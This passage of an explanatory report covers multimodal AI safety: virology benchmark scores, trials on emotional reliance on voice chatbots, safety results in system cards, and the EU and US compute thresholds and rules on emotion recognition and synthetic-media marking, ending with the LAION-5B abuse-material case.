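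The conclusion is plausible for knowledge, since a model that cannot plan a cyberattack in writing is unlikely to be able to plan one in speech. It is less certain for refusals, because a model with the same knowledge in both modalities may still refuse less reliably in one of them.

### Image input and the virology test

OpenAI had made a similar judgement about images in 2023. In a footnote about weapons, self-replication and other risks, the GPT-4V card stated that "image input does not meaningfully alter the capabilities for these categories". It added that these areas had not been a key focus of the tests. The judgement had some support at the time, because GPT-4V was unreliable with scientific figures. It merged labels that were close together and missed mathematical symbols.

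The Virology Capabilities Test, a later benchmark from 2025, allows a partial check. It measures practical laboratory knowledge, and many of its questions include images. eWeek reported that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, according to Time. TakeoverBench's results page, *Biological weapons development*, lists 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

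These scores make it unsafe to apply the 2023 judgement to later models, but they don't show that image input caused the improvement. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested models on only the questions without images, and o3 still did about twice as well as expert virologists. Most of its advantage may therefore come from general knowledge and reasoning. Measuring the effect of image input would require testing the same model on the same questions with and without the pictures.

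Image input lets a model attempt more of the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which tested its model only on text, left out 172 of 279 questions because they need images. OpenAI now gives such questions more attention. For its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it ran 350 unpublished virology questions that combine text and images, and every model it tested beat the experts' 22.1%.

### Emotional reliance on voice

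The GPT-4o card also warned that a human-like voice might make people attached to the model. During early testing, OpenAI noticed users saying things like "This is our last day together." The remarks seemed harmless, but the company had no evidence about longer use and promised to study it.

OpenAI then ran a randomised trial with the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes the trial, in which researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or on any topic).

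For the same amount of daily use, people in both voice groups ended the study slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who typed. On a dependence scale from 1 to 5, the estimated score was 0.07 points lower for the neutral voice than for text, and 0.11 points lower for the engaging voice. This goes against the expectation that a more human-like voice would create more dependence.

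The advantage faded among people who used the chatbot for longer each day. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and used the chatbot more compulsively than heavy users of text. In all groups, people who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. This does not prove that the extra time harmed them, because participants chose how long to talk, and people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more.

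Adjusting for time spent with the chatbot may also make voice look better than it is. The text group averaged 4.35 minutes a day, the neutral-voice group 5.56 and the engaging-voice group 6.16. If voice leads people to talk for longer, and longer use increases dependence, the adjustment removes part of voice's effect. Fang and colleagues also had no group without a chatbot, so they could not tell whether using one at all made people better or worse off.

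In a companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers on 398,707 conversations from outside the trial, looking for signs of emotional use such as seeking support. Most of these signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, however, the same classifiers flagged the most emotional content in the text group.

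The most likely reason is that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice when they can, whereas participants in the trial had no choice. The two studies also counted differently, one by conversation and the other by message. GPT-4o's more natural speech does not seem to explain the difference, because Phang and colleagues found slightly more emotional cues with the older Voice Mode, which passed transcripts to a text model, than with the newer one.

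They also found that a small number of users had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. The trial provides little evidence about such users, because its participants averaged about five minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged under 28.

### Images and audio in the system cards of 2026

OpenAI now tests image safety with prohibited requests that combine a picture and text. GPT-5.5 responded safely to between 98.1% and 98.7% of these requests in each category tested (hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content). OpenAI dropped its earlier image tests for illicit behaviour and attack planning because its general safety tests cover the same harms. Unless those general tests include enough images, OpenAI is again assuming that safety training carries over from text to images. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model generally did better than its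 predecessor on the same kind of image test.

Audio testing has changed more. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports results on two sets of prompts. One set comes from recordings of real users who agreed to share them. For the other, OpenAI generated difficult requests from its safety policies and converted them to speech. These are the shares of safe responses from the earlier Advanced Voice Mode (AVM) and from GPT-Live-1:

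| Category | AVM, real users | GPT-Live-1, real users | AVM, synthetic | GPT-Live-1, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

OpenAI built the real-user set around cases that the older system had handled badly, so some improvement was likely. The most informative results are for emotional reliance, where GPT-Live-1 did much better than AVM on synthetic prompts but slightly worse on real ones, although the drop was not statistically significant. OpenAI cautions that a good synthetic score may not carry over to real use, where conversations are longer and more ambiguous and some users are persistent. The same caution applies to GPT-4o's 2024 results, which also came from synthetic speech.

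Red teamers also tested GPT-Live with distorted audio. In 2024, OpenAI had only anecdotal evidence that such audio was a weakness. The company reports that its fixes for the problems the testers found held up in later rounds, but it has published no scores for tests with noise or interruptions.

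## Training compute and the rules for multimodal models

OpenAI decided for itself which safety tests to run on GPT-4V and GPT-4o. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union wanted to impose duties on developers of the most powerful models. They needed a way to identify those models, preferably before training had finished, and both chose training compute.

### How much compute the models used

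Few developers publish this figure. The estimates below come from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models.

| Model | Date | Modalities | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Text | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| CLIP | January 2021 | Images and text | 1.0 × 10²² |
| Flamingo | April 2022 | Images, video and text | 2.2 × 10²³ |
| ViT-22B | February 2023 | Images only | 1.9 × 10²³ |
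| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Images and text | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| LLaVA | April 2023 | Images and text | 7.8 × 10²² |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | Text, images, audio and video | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Text, images, audio and video | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

Before 2020, the largest vision models and the largest language models used similar amounts of training compute. In late 2019, Google's language model T5-11B took 3.3 × 10²² FLOP to train, and Noisy Student, an image classifier, took 2.6 × 10²². Compute for language models then grew faster, and vision-only models never caught up. ViT-22B, Google's very large 2023 image model, used less compute than GPT-3 had almost three years earlier. GPT-4 came out a month after ViT-22B and used about 110 times as much compute.

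Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, counted 81 models above 10²³ FLOP, of which 69 were language models and only five combined vision and language. But the two largest, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, added image input to their language abilities. Epoch AI attributes the growth of language models to the success of the transformer, though this can't be the whole explanation, because ViT-22B, a vision model, is a transformer too.

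In the table, the growth rate of training compute depends heavily on the starting point. Compute rose 3,800-fold in the 3.35 years from CLIP to GPT-4o, or about 12-fold a year. From GPT-3 to GPT-4o, it rose about 120-fold in just under four years, or 3.4-fold a year.

Only the second figure is evidence of the trend, because it compares two OpenAI flagship models. CLIP was a research encoder trained with about a thirtieth of GPT-3's compute, even though GPT-3 had come out seven months earlier. Rahman and colleagues used a similar growth rate, fourfold a year, to project that the top models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024.

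Epoch AI labels the three largest estimates in the table low-precision. It estimated GPT-4's compute from the training hardware and the length of the training run. For GPT-4o, it had only benchmark scores. It used models with known compute to fit a curve relating compute to score on each benchmark, then read off the compute that would match GPT-4o's score. The final GPT-4o estimate is the median across benchmarks.

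When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. An error of that size in GPT-4o's estimate would put the growth in compute since GPT-3 between 2.8-fold and 4.1-fold a year, so the trend is more reliable than the individual estimate. The benchmarks mostly test text, so the estimate may leave out some of the compute that OpenAI used for sound and images.

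### The thresholds in law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, describe how they protected it, and share the results of red teaming. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The order did not distinguish between text, images and sound.

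No model in the table reached 10²⁶, and Gemini Ultra came closest at half that amount. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. In Epoch AI's data, the first model above the threshold is xAI's Grok 3, released four weeks later.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a lower threshold. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law then treats the model as posing a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

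Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and GPT-4o each used more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. GPT-4o would fall below that threshold only if its estimate were almost four times too high, which is possible but unlikely. The developers have better information, and the Commission expects their own estimates to be accurate to within 30%.

A developer can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities despite the compute used. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists seven, including compute, benchmark results and the number of users. Criterion (d) is "the input and output modalities of the model", with text to image and "multi-modality" among its examples. The criterion also mentions thresholds for high-impact capabilities "for each modality", although Article 51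 sets a single compute threshold for all modalities.

Modality has a more direct role in a lower threshold, which determines whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set two conditions:

1. Training took more than 10²³ FLOP.
2. The model can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video.

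Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. To estimate a language model's training compute, the guidelines give the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. By this formula, training a model with 600 million parameters on 36 trillion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, just over the threshold.

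The Commission gives language special weight because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It also includes image and video generators because their output is flexible enough to serve many purposes. Both conditions are only indicative. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech would not count as general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP could.

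ViT-22B and Flamingo used almost the same compute, but only Flamingo would count as general-purpose, because it generates text. ViT-22B generates neither language nor pictures, so it fails the second condition. CLIP fails both conditions. LLaVA generates text but used too little compute. It would have passed under the Commission's first draft, which proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the threshold because several of the small models it was based on came from academic groups or research non-profits and were not the kind the Commission wanted to regulate.

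The EU has delayed other parts of the Act, but not these rules. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, which would include any in the table, have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the 10²⁵ threshold in the official text.

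### How well compute stands in for risk

LLaVA shows a weakness in using compute this way, because teaching the model to use images added too little compute to change the rounded total. Its language model, Vicuna, came from Meta's LLaMA, whose 13-billion-parameter version trained on about 1 trillion tokens. The Commission's formula gives 6 × 13 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 7.8 × 10²² FLOP for LLaMA alone, the same as Epoch AI's figure for all of LLaVA.

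The training time of LLaVA-1.5, about a day on eight GPUs, allows a rough estimate of that addition. The Commission's second formula multiplies the number of chips by the time in seconds, their peak speed and the share of that speed in use. With its assumptions for Nvidia's A100 chip, the result is

8 × 86,400 × (3 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is about 0.13% of the compute behind the language model. Training CLIP took another 1.0 × 10²², but the LLaVA team also got that encoder ready-made. Including CLIP, the total would be about 8.8 × 10²², still below the Commission's threshold.

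A developer can therefore add a modality with almost no effect on total compute, but the risks can change much more. A model that accepts photographs might identify a stranger, and one that speaks might imitate someone's voice, yet adding either ability would bring the model barely any closer to a compute threshold.

The gap is widest when one company modifies another's model. Under the guidelines, the modifying company normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. LLaVA-1.5's visual training used about 1/250 of that amount. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could in principle treat the addition of vision or speech as significant even if it used little compute. However, the Commission's FAQ describes the one-third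 rule as the deciding condition.

The original developer cannot avoid responsibility as easily, because the Commission treats everything it does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If the model already counts as a systemic risk, the developer must keep assessing it, including after adding a modality.

EU regulators treat training compute as a rough guide to a model's capabilities, not a direct measure of risk. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* describes it as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and calls for adjusting the threshold over time and adding benchmarks. In its guidelines, the Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy", but argues that it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Developers can also make this estimate before training starts, when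 there is no model to test. Another European Commission document, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, acknowledges that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks, for instance because of their reach. The Commission can designate such models as posing systemic risk.

This is a good defence of compute as a first filter for general capability, but a weaker answer to the problem of new modalities. Each model must be designated separately, and its impact must be equivalent to that of the most advanced models. A modest model that is very good at cloning voices might never qualify. The filter is also becoming less selective. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by about mid-2025, and Rahman and colleagues had already warned that thresholds would need to rise to stay focused on the leading models.

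### Rules aimed at images, sound and video

Other parts of the AI Act regulate modalities directly, whatever the training compute. Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text, from small voice generators to GPT-4o, to mark the output in machine-readable form so that others can detect it as artificial. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* lists some exceptions, such as source code and very short strings of text.

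This marking duty began on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave systems already on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duty now covers both old and new systems. According to Addleshaw Goddard, people and businesses who publish deep fakes must also label them clearly, though routine touch-ups to a photograph do not count.

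The Act is stricter about emotion recognition. Its text, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban has applied since February 2025 and has been enforceable since that August. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of turnover.

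The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, but not from text (Agent Scout, 2026). A tool that judges an employee's mood from the sound of a call would be illegal, while one that uses only a transcript would not fall under this ban. The ban therefore matters more for GPT-4o, which processes audio directly, than for the older Voice Mode, which relied on transcripts.

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal, but the Act classes it as "high-risk", which brings duties such as risk management. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from Cuatrecasas, explains that the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including biometric ones. A separate duty to tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition started in August 2026.

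### Meta's restriction and the LAION-5B dataset

Data law also affected where companies released multimodal models. In July 2024, Meta told Axios that it would withhold its coming multimodal Llama models from the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Meta was concerned less about the AI Act than about European privacy law and the use of Europeans' data for training. When it released Llama 3.2 that September, the terms for the vision models excluded individuals and companies based in the EU, though Europeans could still use products that other companies had built with the models. Llama 4, released in April 2025, carried the same restriction.

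Training compute does not explain Meta's decision to withhold the Llama 3.2 vision models from Europe. Meta offered the text-only Llama 3.1 405B there, even though that model could face the Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models. Epoch AI estimates that its training used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the systemic-risk threshold. The smaller Llama 3.2 vision model used 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a sixty-fifth as much.

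Training data could also include links to illegal images, as researchers found with LAION-5B. LAION, a German non-profit, had collected links to 5.85 billion captioned images from the web and published them openly. It used CLIP to filter out pairs whose image and caption did not match, but this could not ensure that the remaining images were legal. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that it suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The researchers relied largely on digital fingerprints of known abuse images, so they could have missed material that nobody had catalogued.

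LAION withdrew the dataset at once. In August 2024, it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after checking the links against lists from child-protection organisations and removing 2,236 links. These steps could not change copies of the original that others had already downloaded or models they had already trained on it, including early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

Compute thresholds offer little protection here. Epoch AI reports that even Stable Diffusion 3, from 2024, used less than 10²³ FLOP, the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model. The Digital Omnibus is more direct. It bans AI systems designed to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, its grace period for the ban ended on 2 December 2026. The ban applies to what a system is designed to generate,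 so it does not require developers to check their training images for abuse material.
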